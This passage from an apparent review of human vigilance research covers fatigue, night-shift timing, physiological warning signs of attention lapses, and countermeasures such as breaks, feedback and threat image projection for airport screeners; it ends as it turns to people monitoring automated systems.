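The watch itself can also tire people, even when they have slept well. In *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, Chong and Baldwin (2021) distinguish two forms of this fatigue. Active fatigue comes from sustained mental load, as when a controller handles a crowded radar screen for an hour. Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do, as when a driver monitors a car that steers itself along an empty road. Chong and Baldwin connect active fatigue with the resource depletion account and passive fatigue with the mindlessness account, which would mean that the two accounts describe different jobs and are not rivals.

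In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, people monitored a simulated self-driving car. As time passed, their pupils shrank, a sign of falling arousal. They reported more mind-wandering by the end and tended to react more slowly to occasional odd tones. This looks like passive fatigue, but someone short of sleep would show much the same signs.

Chong and Baldwin's explanation for active fatigue is more speculative. They suggest that connections between brain cells strengthen during waking activity and that sleep resets them. They doubt that the brain runs out of anything, since its energy use hardly changes between rest and mental work. If strengthened connections were the whole cause of the decline during a watch, only sleep should reverse it. But Mackworth's watchers recovered fully after half an hour away from the clock, presumably without sleeping.

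The remedies suggested by the two accounts, a break and a more engaging task, also apply here, but neither removes sleep pressure. Adding a small duty may keep a bored but rested watcher alert, but it is unreliable for someone who has been awake for 20 hours.

### A night post and a day post

Suppose a control room needs someone to watch the same display from 10:00 to 14:00 and from 02:00 to 06:00. Time on task is four hours in both shifts, so the difference between them depends on the time of day and on when the watchers last slept.

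| | 10:00 to 14:00, awake since 07:00 | 02:00 to 06:00, awake since 07:00 | 02:00 to 06:00, awake since midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours awake | 3 to 7 | 19 to 23 | 2 to 6 |
| Body clock | Morning peak | Low point from about 03:00 | Low point from about 03:00 |
| Expected lapses | Few | Many more, and increasing faster | Close to the daytime level |

The day watch is well timed because it covers the fourth to seventh hours after waking. Valdez's summary of laboratory work, cited by Riz à Porta and colleagues, places the first peak of attention in those hours.

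Basner and Dinges studied people in much the same state as a night watcher who has been up since the previous morning. Their participants got up at 08:00 and stayed awake through the night. In tests taken after 15 to 23 hours awake, they had 10.7 more lapses per 10-minute PVT than in tests taken up to 13 hours awake (95 percent confidence interval 7.8 to 13.7). A test has about 90 prompts, so this is roughly one extra lapse for every eight prompts. The average includes tests at 23:00 and 01:00, so the figure for 02:00 to 06:00 may well be higher.

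One extra lapse in eight on the PVT doesn't mean an equal increase in missed signals on the job. A response after 600 milliseconds counts as a lapse on the test, but it is quick enough for a gauge reading that stays on the screen. A paint inspector who sees each panel for 1.5 seconds has much less time to respond.

A watcher who sleeps in the evening and wakes at midnight should do nearly as well as a day watcher. In Cohen's experiment, reactions stayed close to normal for at least the first six hours after waking, whatever the time of day. But that evening sleep is hard to get. People who go to bed at 16:00 are trying to sleep when the body clock most strongly promotes wakefulness, and many will manage only a few hours. After several such days, they will be working with a sleep debt at the time of day when it impairs them most.

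The danger also continues after the night shift ends. In Basner and Dinges's data, the effect of sleep loss was clearest between 09:00 and 11:00 the next morning, after 25 to 27 hours awake. A watcher who stays on to cover for a late colleague, or drives home after a long handover, may be more impaired than at 04:00.

Duty-time rules deal with only part of this. At the airport in Riz à Porta's study, national regulation allows screeners to work at most three night or early morning shifts in a row, followed by at least 48 hours off. This limits sleep debt, but a screener could follow the rule and still start a shift after 18 hours awake. The rule may also make screeners face the difficult first night more often, and some studies find that workers adapt when they stay on nights for longer. Other studies find that safety gets worse with each successive night, so a limit of three is a reasonable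 compromise given the unsettled evidence.

Limits on hours alone can be too loose at night and too strict by day. A supervisor can also ask when each watcher last woke from a main sleep and count the hours from then to the end of the post, a check that most rotas lack. PVT performance begins to fall after about 16 hours awake, so a night post that would run past that point should go to someone else or start after a proper sleep. If nobody else is available, the supervisor should at least shorten each unbroken watch and avoid making that person the only one watching the display.

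## Detecting the decline from brain and body signals

Even with a well-planned rota, a supervisor can't tell when a particular watcher's attention starts to drift, and test signals reveal a lapse only after the watcher has missed one. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the decline in the brain, eyes and heart, hoping to build an instrument that warns before a miss.

To be useful, a measure must change over the watch, and the change must track the same person's misses. A measure that only separates good watchers from poor ones can't show when a good watcher is getting worse. The change must also come early enough for someone to act. Many studies have found measures that change over a watch, but far fewer have checked whether those measures could give a timely warning.

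### The brain's response to a signal

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The brain's response to a single event is too faint to stand out from its other activity, so researchers average the recordings from many similar events to get an event-related potential. One part of it, the P3b, is a positive wave that peaks at least 300 milliseconds after an event and is largest for rare events that the person is looking for. It seems to appear only once the brain has categorized the event.

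Haubert, Walsh and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, recorded the P3b during a simulated air traffic task. Every two seconds for 40 minutes, a picture of two jets approaching a city appeared for 0.3 seconds. People pressed a key if the jets were on a collision course, which happened in about one picture in 30.

Among the 28 people in the analysis, sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.88 in the first ten minutes to 3.22 in the last ten, and the criterion rose from 0.22 to 0.43. Those averages correspond to hit rates of roughly 96 percent in the first period and 88 percent in the last, with false alarms at about 2 percent in both. The P3b was smaller in the second half of the watch and peaked later, at 625 milliseconds instead of 594.

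People whose d′ fell most also tended to have the largest drop in the P3b (r = 0.41, or about 17 percent of the variance). Part of this link may arise because the averages seem to include missed signals, which probably produce little P3b. More misses would then shrink the average wave even if the response to each detected signal stayed the same. The delay in the wave did not reliably match the slowing of people's responses.

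Haubert and colleagues think the P3b wave shrank because the task became harder as the watch went on, which fits the depletion account. A smaller P3b can also mean less effort, but the N1, an earlier wave that reflects selective attention, grew during the watch. The researchers took this growth as a sign that people were trying harder. A previous study had found the N1 shrinking over time, though it used another task and recorded from a different part of the scalp.

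In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, people worked for 2 hours and 20 minutes on a task that required them to ignore distracting symbols. As they tired, the P300, the broader wave that includes the P3b, shrank and came later. When the researchers offered money late in the session, the wave returned to its earlier size and people became faster and more accurate, but the delay did not recover. The size of the wave therefore seems to depend partly on how much attention people choose to give, while the delay may reflect something that extra effort can't fix.

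The P3b is a poor basis for a warning, whatever causes it to shrink, because it appears only after the signal. Signals were also so rare that Haubert's group had to average the P3b over 20 minutes at a time. A supervisor could insert test signals to produce more P3bs, but checking whether the watcher reports them measures vigilance more directly.

### Pupils and eyelids

In constant light, pupil size partly follows activity in the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that helps control arousal. Researchers measure the pupil's size before an event, called the baseline, and how much it widens in response.

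In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (Martin, Whittaker and Johnston, 2022), 28 students watched four striped patches that turned together in small steps, twice a second, for 30 minutes. Six times a minute, one patch briefly fell out of step. The students detected 69.2 percent of these changes in the first ten minutes and 59.6 percent in the last ten, and their responses slowed by about 50 milliseconds. Their response criterion rose, but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change.

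The pupil widened less around each key press as the watch went on, while its baseline size showed no reliable change from one ten-minute period to the next. This matches Beatty's 48-minute listening experiment, published decades earlier. Since d′ held steady, a weaker pupil response doesn't necessarily mean someone has become worse at telling signals from other events.

Pupils also widened after missed signals, though less than after hits. The brain may have partly registered signals that the person did not report, as one would expect if a strict criterion caused the misses. But Martin and colleagues point out that some of these "misses" may have been responses that came just too late to count.

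Pupil size predicts individual responses less well than the averages suggest. Across about 4,100 key presses, neither baseline pupil size nor the amount of widening reliably predicted reaction time. In a second experiment, 25 people did three 13-minute blocks of a reaction test similar to the psychomotor vigilance task. The amount of widening explained about 2.5 percent of the variation in reaction time. Baseline size explained almost none of it, and was largest in the final block, when people performed worst.

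Other studies disagree about whether large or small pupils accompany poor performance, and both findings may be right. *Models of sustained attention* (Esterman and Rothlein, 2019) describes experiments in which people's pupils were small when their minds wandered and large when their surroundings distracted them. They responded slowly in both states. An alarm would therefore have to react to pupils that were either too large or too small, with limits set for each watcher.

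A detector based on pupil size would also have to cope with changing light. Martin's participants rested their heads on a chin support inside an enclosure and looked at patches of constant brightness. When a guard glances from a dark screen to a bright window, the light would change pupil size much more than any change in attention would. Even in the controlled setting, the researchers discarded the pupil data for more than a quarter of the trials in the second experiment because of blinks and other gaps.

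Eye closure is easier to interpret, because nobody can read a display with their eyes shut. Drowsiness monitors commonly measure the share of time that the eyelids cover most of the pupil. This is useful for a night watcher who may be falling asleep, but a rested watcher can stare at the screen and still miss a signal. Blinks are harder to use because their timing depends on the task. Martin's participants, for example, tended to blink just after pressing the key.

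### Brain rhythms before a signal

EEG also records continuous rhythms, which researchers sort by frequency. Alpha waves repeat about 8 to 14 times a second and theta waves about 3 to 8 times. Researchers can measure both even when the signal a person is watching for doesn't appear. Both usually get stronger as people spend longer on a task, according to Hemmerich and colleagues.

Alpha is the more promising warning sign of the two. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, stronger alpha over the back of the head just before a rare signal predicted an error. In a driving study, short bursts of alpha became more frequent as drivers took longer to brake. Neither finding shows how many misses an alarm based on alpha would catch, or how often it would go off when the watcher was paying attention.

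Researchers also disagree about what stronger alpha means. It may show that the brain is processing less visual information, and people do have stronger alpha when they report mind-wandering. Others interpret the rise as extra effort to stay alert. If both can happen, an alarm based on alpha alone could fail to distinguish a watcher who is struggling to concentrate from one who has stopped trying. Theta may be a better measure of how long someone has worked than of how well they can still perform. In the experiment with money, activity in roughly the theta range changed as people tired, but the reward did not affect it.

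### Does blood flow measure a resource?

Defenders of the depletion account rely heavily on measurements of blood flow in the brain. An ultrasound probe on the temple can measure how fast blood moves through the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of one side of the brain. If the artery's width stays the same, a higher speed means that more blood is flowing through it. Haubert and colleagues cite several vigilance studies in which blood speed fell during the watch, mainly on the right side.

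Two kinds of experiment link this fall in blood flow to the work of monitoring. Blood flow fell when people had to look for signals but not when they viewed the same display with nothing to detect, so sitting still in front of a screen isn't enough to cause the fall. In a simulated air traffic control task, Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) found that blood flow fell less when people had reliable cues to when a signal was likely.

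This makes blood flow a reasonable marker of monitoring, but not necessarily of remaining capacity. Active brain tissue draws more blood, so flow reflects demand as well as supply. If a watcher starts to daydream, the regions that handle the display might need less blood, and flow there would fall because attention had moved elsewhere. The comparison with passive viewing can't rule this out, since passive viewers had no task to withdraw their attention from. Reliable cues can't rule it out either, because they reduce the work but also give people a reason to return their attention to the display at the right moment.

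Brain scans have the same limitation. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study in which blood flow through regions at the front and top of the brain was lower after a long task than before it, and the drop was related to the decline in performance. This relationship is better evidence than a fall in the group average alone, but either account could explain it.

A surprise reward late in the watch would be a stronger test of depletion, for blood flow as well as for hits. The P300 recovered when people were offered money late in a session, so depletion theorists can't assume that blood flow would stay low.

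### Networks in the brain

Vigilance depends on many brain regions. In 2013 Langner and Eickhoff combined 67 brain-imaging studies of tasks that required attention for more than ten seconds and found 14 clusters of activity, most of them on the right or on both sides. The longer the task, the more the activity was concentrated on the right. In studies of brain injuries, patients with damage to the right frontal lobe had a larger vigilance decrement than patients with damage elsewhere. More complex tasks may involve both sides equally.

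Fortenbaugh and colleagues note that Langner and Eickhoff compared longer tasks with shorter ones and did not test which regions change as a person's performance declines. Hilti and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing people with small and large declines. The link to reaction times differed between the two groups in only one region, which helps to prepare movements. However, each run included just 12 signals. *Default Network Activity Is Associated with Better Performance in a Vigilance Task* notes that classic vigilance tests in general give too few events for this kind of scanning.

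Michael Esterman's group avoided the shortage with its task of fading photographs, in which people respond about once a second, often enough to track how steady their timing is from moment to moment. People made fewer errors during steady spells, which the group calls being "in the zone".

In scans from Esterman's experiments, the default mode network was more active when people were performing steadily. This was surprising because the network is a group of regions that becomes more active when people rest or daydream, and researchers had often treated its activity as a sign of inattention. Regions that usually support attention were more active when performance became erratic, as if people were struggling to refocus.

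Kucyi and colleagues then interrupted a similar task to ask people what they had been thinking about. Activity in the default mode network was higher when people's minds had wandered and also when their timing had been steady, and each link held after controlling for the other. This fits the evidence that daydreaming doesn't always harm performance. But there seems to be a limit, since Esterman and Rothlein report that momentary rises in the network's activity also accompany lapses.

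When people could earn money, their attention regions stayed active in both good and bad spells, whereas without a reward the same people mostly engaged them after errors or during bad spells. High activity in those regions can therefore mean either that a watcher is well prepared or that they have just made a mistake. These moment-to-moment changes are largely independent of the vigilance decrement, so they explain individual lapses better than the decline over a watch.

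Rosenberg and colleagues used brain scans of healthy adults to build a model that predicts attention from the pattern of connections between 268 brain regions. The model also predicted the severity of attention problems in more than 100 children at another site, using scans taken while they were at rest. Later work used it to follow changes in attention within a session. Because the method requires a scanner, it can't be used on operators while they monitor a control room.

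### Heart rate

The time between heartbeats varies slightly from beat to beat. Greater variation at rest usually means more activity in the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. Some researchers also connect greater variation with better control of thoughts and emotions.

McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, measured heart-rate variability in people who watched a simulated pressure gauge for 30 minutes, took a break of nearly six minutes and then watched for ten more. The heart-rate analysis covered 31 of the 32 participants. On average, heart-rate variability did not reliably change during the watch. In the last ten minutes before the break, it rose in some people and fell in others.

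How much a person's detection declined was related to their variability before the watch and to how much it changed when they started and stopped, but not to changes during the watch. People with more variability at rest declined more, which is the opposite of what the link between higher variability and better self-control would suggest.

McGarry and colleagues propose that employers might one day use these measurements to screen watchers, or to stop someone whose variability falls sharply at the start, but this would be premature. The study was exploratory, and the model that included the decline in detection explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the heart data. Resting values also ranged from roughly 11 to 65 milliseconds, so a single threshold would make little sense.

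### Warning systems outside the laboratory

Wrist-worn devices can collect heart signals throughout a shift without interrupting the work. In *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) combined heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate, blood oxygen and a sports watch's own stress rating, all recorded by the watch, into one score. They took roughly two-minute readings before and after work from 38 air traffic controllers on live shifts and 13 trainees in a simulator.

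In the simulator, higher scores correlated with slower reactions on a psychomotor vigilance task (r = 0.63). Among working controllers, the two were not reliably related (r = −0.12). Aich and colleagues suggest that a single reaction test in the field was too noisy. That is possible, but the score still lacks support in the workplace, where an employer would use it.

The score fell after work in both groups, and the researchers interpret this as the drop in arousal that accompanies declining vigilance. Their simulator data make that interpretation doubtful, because lower scores in the simulator went with faster reactions. The trainees' reactions were also slightly faster after the session than before it, though not reliably. The score might have fallen because people were calmer once work was over.

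Aich's group also trained five standard machine-learning classifiers to tell readings taken before work from those taken after it. Some did well on new people from the same setting. When the researchers trained them on controllers and tested them on trainees, or the reverse, every one failed in at least one direction. The combined score still detected the change in both groups. But telling "before" from "after" is much easier than predicting a lapse, because differences in posture, time of day or relief at finishing could be enough to separate the two sets of readings. The researchers did not test continuous monitoring or report a rate of false warnings.

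That rate would largely decide whether such a system was usable. Suppose a watcher lapses in 2 percent of the minutes on watch, and a detector catches 80 percent of those minutes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. In 1,000 minutes it would give 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so about three in four would be false. A watcher who got a false warning about every 20 minutes would soon have reason to ignore all the warnings.

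An employer considering a detector should therefore ask for results from people and workplaces that played no part in building it. The results should show what share of missed signals the detector predicted, how many seconds ahead it warned of each one, and how many false warnings it gave per hour. The employer can then run the detector silently at the real post for a few weeks and compare its warnings with the test signals that workers miss.

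## Choosing countermeasures

A countermeasure can raise detection throughout a watch, keep it from falling, or do both. Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls steadily from 85 to 70 percent over two hours, for an average of about 78. A clearer display that adds 10 points throughout raises the average to about 88 but leaves the decline just as steep. Breaks that hold the hit rate at 85 remove the decline but raise the average only to 85. The watcher would catch more signals over the whole watch with the clearer display, but more in the last half hour with the breaks.

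To tell whether a countermeasure slows the decline in detection or only raises detection overall, Robison and colleagues recommend comparing people with and without it over time. If it only raises detection overall, both groups decline equally fast. An easy task can hide the difference, because people who catch nearly everything show little decline with or without help.

Few researchers have compared many remedies on the same task. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes the main exception, a US Army programme. In 14 experiments, about 600 National Guard trainees sat in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that flashed in turn, four a second. They pressed a button when a lamp failed to light, which happened between 6 and 24 times an hour. Most groups had only 20 people, so the experiments could easily have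 missed a modest benefit.

### Breaks and changes of task

Rest breaks have the best evidence for stopping the decline. In two of the Army experiments, trainees watched for three half-hour periods, and some left the booth for ten minutes between periods. Detection stayed high and almost constant among those who took breaks, but got markedly worse among those who didn't. This was true at both 6 and 24 signals an hour. Mackworth also found no decline in people who alternated half hours at the clock with half hours of rest.

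The watcher should know when the break will end. Helton and Russell suggest that some breaks fail because people don't know this and keep watching for the task to restart, so they are still monitoring during the break.

Ariga and Lleras argued in 2011 that people may not need rest. They proposed that a goal has less effect on the mind when it stays active for too long, and that briefly dropping the goal restores its effect. They reported that brief, rare switches to another task prevented the vigilance decrement.

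Helton and Russell's experiment with 521 students gives more support to rest. After an interruption of just under two minutes, sensitivity (A′) rose by 0.053 in students who had rested and fell by 0.043 in those who had kept watching. It did not change reliably in students who had done a memory task with letters (a rise of about 0.02), done a memory task with dot positions, or watched for a different signal. Switching tasks was therefore better than continuing, but worse than resting. The experiment doesn't rule out Ariga and Lleras's idea, because the session lasted only about seven minutes and the interruption took up a quarter of it.

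Changing the display while keeping the task the same seems to help even less. In *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality*, 164 students pressed a key in time with a pulsing cube for two periods of about 11 minutes. Between the periods, everyone paused for at least a minute, and about half switched from a monitor to a virtual reality headset or the reverse. Reported mind-wandering fell by 22 points on a 100-point scale among those who switched and by 2 points among the rest. But the switchers' timing was no steadier, and their mind-wandering soon rose again, so that most of the difference had gone by the end of the second period.

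The study is only weak evidence about rotating people between posts, because its participants kept time with a cube rather than detecting rare signals. It does show that people can feel more focused after a change without performing better. Until test signals show otherwise, a supervisor should not count a move to another screen as a break. Work that requires no watching, such as searching bags by hand, is a safer choice.

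### The 20-minute rule at airports

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits continuous monitoring at European airports. People who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stop reviewing them for at least 10 minutes. The rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, and the same limit covers hold baggage and cargo. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation but left this limit unchanged.

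The limit apparently comes from laboratory research on vigilance, and a direct test with working screeners did not support it. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners examined X-ray images in two one-hour sessions. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the other worked without breaks. Sensitivity did not fall in either group, and breaks had no reliable effect on hits or false alarms, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

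Breaks can't restore performance that people haven't lost, so this result doesn't contradict the Army experiments. It may also apply poorly to a real checkpoint, because at least one in eight of the study's images contained a threat. In the four-month field experiment described earlier, screeners who could work for up to an hour said that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and that the ideal session was about 32 minutes.

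The rate at which images appear probably matters more than the exact time limit. Hits at airports fell mainly when screeners worked fast, and *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for aviation security research, puts the start of such a decline at ten minutes. A fixed 20-minute limit may therefore be shorter than necessary on a quiet morning and too long during a rush. For a fast display, 20 minutes on and 10 minutes off is a reasonable starting point until a supervisor has data from test signals.

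### Supervision, feedback and money

Supervision produced one of the largest benefits in the Army experiments. During a 135-minute watch, a lieutenant colonel or master sergeant visited each supervised trainee about four times. Supervised trainees made about 36 percent as many errors as unsupervised trainees, and in the last 25 minutes their detection rate was apparently 46 percentage points higher. Detection still fell in both groups, so supervision mainly raised performance throughout the watch. The visitor's rank made no reliable difference.

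Some of that benefit probably came from other parts of the visits. The officers gave feedback by pointing out missed signals, and their arrival interrupted a dull task. The unsupervised trainees were also told they could do anything that didn't interfere with detecting signals, which may have encouraged them to relax. But the effect of being observed is probably not an artifact of this design. By the same measure, Fraser's presence in the room cut errors to about 41 percent. Company alone did less, since trainees who sat in pairs but reported signals separately did not reliably outperform those who sat alone.

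Feedback had surprisingly little effect in the Army programme. Over an hour, a green light marked hits and a red light marked misses. Trainees who got feedback on every signal did best, followed by those who got it on half, but the differences were not reliable and performance declined overall. Mackworth, however, had found that feedback prevented the decline. Robison and colleagues list 13 publications in which feedback improved performance on a watch and four that report at least one failure. Feedback raised detection throughout the watch in some of the successful experiments and also reduced the decline in others, including Robison's first two.

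False feedback can also help, even when it is unrelated to people's performance. Watchers may therefore benefit partly from believing that someone is checking their work, which would also help to explain the effect of the officers' visits. Supervisors still shouldn't give false feedback, because watchers who discover it will have reason to ignore accurate feedback.

The benefits of feedback sometimes continue after it stops. Robison and colleagues describe an experiment by Teo and colleagues in which soldiers practised finding improvised bombs. Those who had received feedback did better on a later test without it, but their detection still declined during the test. In the Army programme, trainees who had received feedback did no better than the others in a 90-minute session without it. Earlier feedback may improve a watcher's overall performance for a while, but it's a poor substitute for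 continuing feedback for preventing a decline. Follow-up tests also can't show whether the benefit lasts for months at work.

Money had an even shorter effect. Bergum and Lehr paid some trainees 20 cents for each signal they caught and deducted 20 cents for each one they missed. The paid group did better for the first 20 minutes of an hour's watch, then no better than the unpaid group. In the next session, when nobody was paid, the previously paid group began by doing as well as the other group but did worse after the first half hour. A temporary bonus may therefore cause more misses after it ends than it prevents while it lasts. The experiment doesn't show what permanent performance pay would do, and Esterman's results suggest that the prospect of a single large loss may sustain attention better than many small ones.

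Telling people when the watch would end was no better overall. Trainees who knew the time improved by 18 percent between the fourth and fifth of five periods, but only after they had fallen well below the control group. A late burst of effort may therefore hide poor performance in the middle of a shift, so a supervisor should place some test signals in the middle.

### Artificial signals

Airports can give feedback on rare signals because they create some of them, using threat image projection (TIP) software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a message appears after each hit or miss, and also when the screener reports a threat in an image where the software hasn't added one.

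The idea predates airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 about earlier proposals for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

TIP should make screeners more willing to report threats because it makes signals more common. But in the four-month airport experiment, only about 6,000 of 250,000 images (roughly one in 40) contained a projected threat, so signals were still rare and some reluctance to report them probably remains. Any extra hits may also come with extra false alarms, as in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment.

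It's hard to say how many more real threats screeners catch because of threat image projection (TIP). Airports use TIP images to measure the hit rate, so their data can't show how the same screeners would do without TIP. The case for TIP therefore rests mostly on laboratory evidence about feedback and signal probability.

Artificial signals have to resemble real ones to help. In another Army experiment, some trainees also had to respond to a loud tone or a separate light in the centre of the display. They caught no more of the real signals than the control group and tended to catch slightly fewer. Bergum and Lehr note that earlier studies with better results had used false signals identical to the real ones or similar in intensity.

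TIP images don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners with 600 images from a European airport. About one image in six had a visible sign that the threat was fake. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Odd angles made threats easier to detect, but apparent overlap with solid objects had no reliable effect.

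The researchers estimate that screeners at this airport would have missed 12.8 percent of projected threats instead of 11.7 percent if none had lain at an odd angle. The existing figures therefore overstate screeners' performance only slightly. Threats were also obvious fakes in about 45 percent of images of loose items in trays, compared with about 7 percent of images of bags. Projecting threats into moderately full bags would avoid many of these obvious fakes.

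A larger danger is that screeners might learn to spot the fake images that TIP inserts instead of real weapons. TIP scores could then rise while detection of real threats fell. To check for this, an airport can occasionally send harmless physical replicas through the scanner and compare how often screeners catch them with TIP scores from similar bags.

### Clearer signals and automated alerts

A clearer display can raise detection from the first minute without requiring more effort from the watcher. Bergum and Lehr compared the ring of lamps with a meter whose needle normally stayed near the centre and swung about 15 degrees when a signal came. The 80 trainees detected 94.9 percent of signals on the meter and 82.2 percent on the lamps, so the meter cut misses by about 70 percent. Detection also declined little with the meter, although this may be partly because scores were already close to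 100 percent.

Few jobs allow a change this drastic, because designers cannot control the appearance of a tumour or a weapon. But in a control room, they can often keep an alarm on the screen until someone acknowledges it, or show the difference between two readings instead of asking the watcher to compare them. Slowing the stream of events should also help. If nobody can slow the work, a supervisor can divide it between two people, though this means paying a second salary.

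Software can also draw the watcher's attention to suspicious events. The benefit depends heavily on how often its alerts are right. This share, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the signal probability, $h$ the share of signals that trigger an alert, and $f$ the share of ordinary events that do. Suppose one event in 1,000 is a signal and the software flags 90 percent of signals and 5 percent of ordinary events. Then only about one alert in 57 is right. If the software flagged just 0.5 percent of ordinary events, about one alert in seven would be right.

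Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, describes a "cry-wolf effect", in which too many false alarms lead operators to start ignoring the alerts. A stricter software setting makes each alert more believable but usually misses more signals. The operator then has to find those signals unaided, perhaps after learning to rely on the alerts.

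Regulators have not settled how to handle mistakes by automated alarms. In February 2026, members of a European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) group discussed research into the side effects of these mistakes, according to ECAC's *News Point* (2026). Before introducing alerts, a supervisor should use past events to calculate the PPV (the share of alerts that are correct) at the real signal probability, because a demonstration in which half of the events are signals makes almost any system look reliable.

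### Stimulants, naps and brain stimulation

Benzedrine, an amphetamine, kept the performance of Mackworth's watchers from declining, but giving it to staff routinely is not reasonable. Caffeine is a more practical stimulant. It helps most against sleepiness, so it makes more sense at 04:00 than for a rested watcher at 10:00. It doesn't make up for lost sleep, and coffee late in a night shift can make it harder to sleep afterwards. A nap makes up for some lost sleep, but the watcher needs time to become fully alert before returning to the display.

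Exercise, noise and music are weaker choices. They may raise arousal for a time, but low arousal is only one possible cause of missed signals. Keeping the body busy isn't enough, since the performance of people who pressed a key for every ordinary jump of Mackworth's clock still declined. Noise and music can also cover sounds the watcher needs to hear. If watchers want music on a purely visual job, a supervisor can allow it on some watches and compare how well they detect test signals with and without it.

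Researchers have also tried to improve vigilance by passing a weak electric current through the scalp. Some experiments have found a smaller decline, but many have found no effect. Even the positive results come from laboratory tasks, so an employer has no good reason to buy the equipment. Hopkins's ultrasound experiment also suggested that altering arousal directly may not affect the decline.

### Selecting and training watchers

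Some people are consistently better at monitoring than others. In the four-month airport experiment, differences between screeners explained 9.9 percent of the variation in hits, while time on task, workload, time of day and the date together explained only 1.8 percent. Choosing the right people could therefore matter more than adjusting the length of sessions, but it is hard for employers to identify them before they start.

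Personality did not predict performance in Wohleber's drone experiment, and a person's score on a listening task is a weak guide to their score on a visual one. Bergum and Lehr found that older trainees did better in a group that had heard their scores on a practice test (r = 0.45), but age was not reliably linked to performance in the control group. All the trainees were between 18 and 26, so the study is no basis for hiring by age. The best available test is probably a trial on the actual job, long enough to show how the person performs near the end of a watch.

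Training has better support, at least for finding signals that are hard to recognise. Schwaninger and Wales report that airport screeners got better at detection overall after a year of computer-based training, which adapts its difficulty to each person's progress. This doesn't show that their performance declined less during a session. Practice did remove the decline in Fisk and Schneider's experiments, but only for signals that people could learn to recognise almost automatically.

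It is less clear whether people should train with frequent signals. The studies in the National Academies chapter found that such training improved later performance. In the Army programme, however, 45 minutes with frequent signals did not reliably help trainees in a later session with rare ones. Frequent signals are useful early in training because they give beginners more chances to learn what to look for. Before starting real watches, though, trainees should practise at a realistic signal rate and be told how rare signals will be.

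Certification usually measures skill instead of endurance. Under the EU rules in force since January 2026, people who operate X-ray equipment must pass a standardised image test to qualify and again to recertify. Someone can pass such a test and still miss obvious weapons at the end of a long session.

### What to try first

Test signals should come first, because a supervisor can't judge any other remedy without them. If watchers mostly miss faint signals, a clearer display or better training is the natural next step. If they miss obvious ones, mainly late in the watch, rest is a better choice.

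Where both problems occur, it makes sense to improve the display before the rota. A clearer signal helps on every watch and doesn't depend on the watcher's mood, whereas extra breaks need relief staff every day. If a new display would take months, the supervisor can introduce breaks immediately.

Visits from a supervisor and feedback on test signals come next. They are inexpensive, but someone has to keep providing them. The supervisor should not introduce automated alerts until it is known how often they will be wrong, because watchers who have learned to ignore them may be slow to trust a better version. Caffeine and naps are for night posts where sleepiness is the problem, after the supervisor has improved the hours as much as possible. Temporary bonuses and brain stimulation are not worth trying on current evidence.

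It is best to change one thing at a time and compare hits and false alarms early and late in the watch.

| Remedy | Detection throughout | Decline during the watch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer signal | Higher | Smaller | Good, mostly from laboratories |
| Scheduled rest | Higher after the first period | Small or absent | Strong in laboratories, but no gain for screeners in an hour-long test |
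| Supervisor's visits | Much higher | Still present | One Army experiment, with support from Fraser's work |
| Feedback | Usually higher | Sometimes smaller | Many experiments, with some failures |
| Realistic artificial signals | Probably higher, with more false alarms | Unclear | Mostly indirect |
| Automated alerts | Higher if usually right | Unclear | Depends on the system |
| Training | Higher | Usually still present | Good for skill, weak for endurance |
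| Caffeine or a nap | Higher in sleepy people | Probably smaller in sleepy people | Useful for sleep loss, less certain for rested watchers |
| Temporary bonus | Higher only briefly | Still present | One Army experiment, with a loss afterwards |
| Brain stimulation | Unclear | Sometimes smaller | Mixed, with many null results |

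## Assigning people to watch automated systems

In many jobs a machine now does the whole task and a person watches it for mistakes. According to the National Academies chapter, Sheridan described this change in 1970 as a shift from active to supervisory control.

When a person monitors an automated system, the signal is a failure of the machine, so improving the machine makes the signal rarer. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets one in 100 wrong. The watcher sees about ten errors a day and soon learns what they look like. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 100,000, an error comes about once every 100 days. The watcher spends the time between errors confirming correct decisions and gets almost no practice at recognising wrong ones. People are also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Engineers tend to fix the common errors first, so the remaining ones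 may be unfamiliar.

### The failure-detection experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation poorly when they come to rely on it. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while software handled the gauges.

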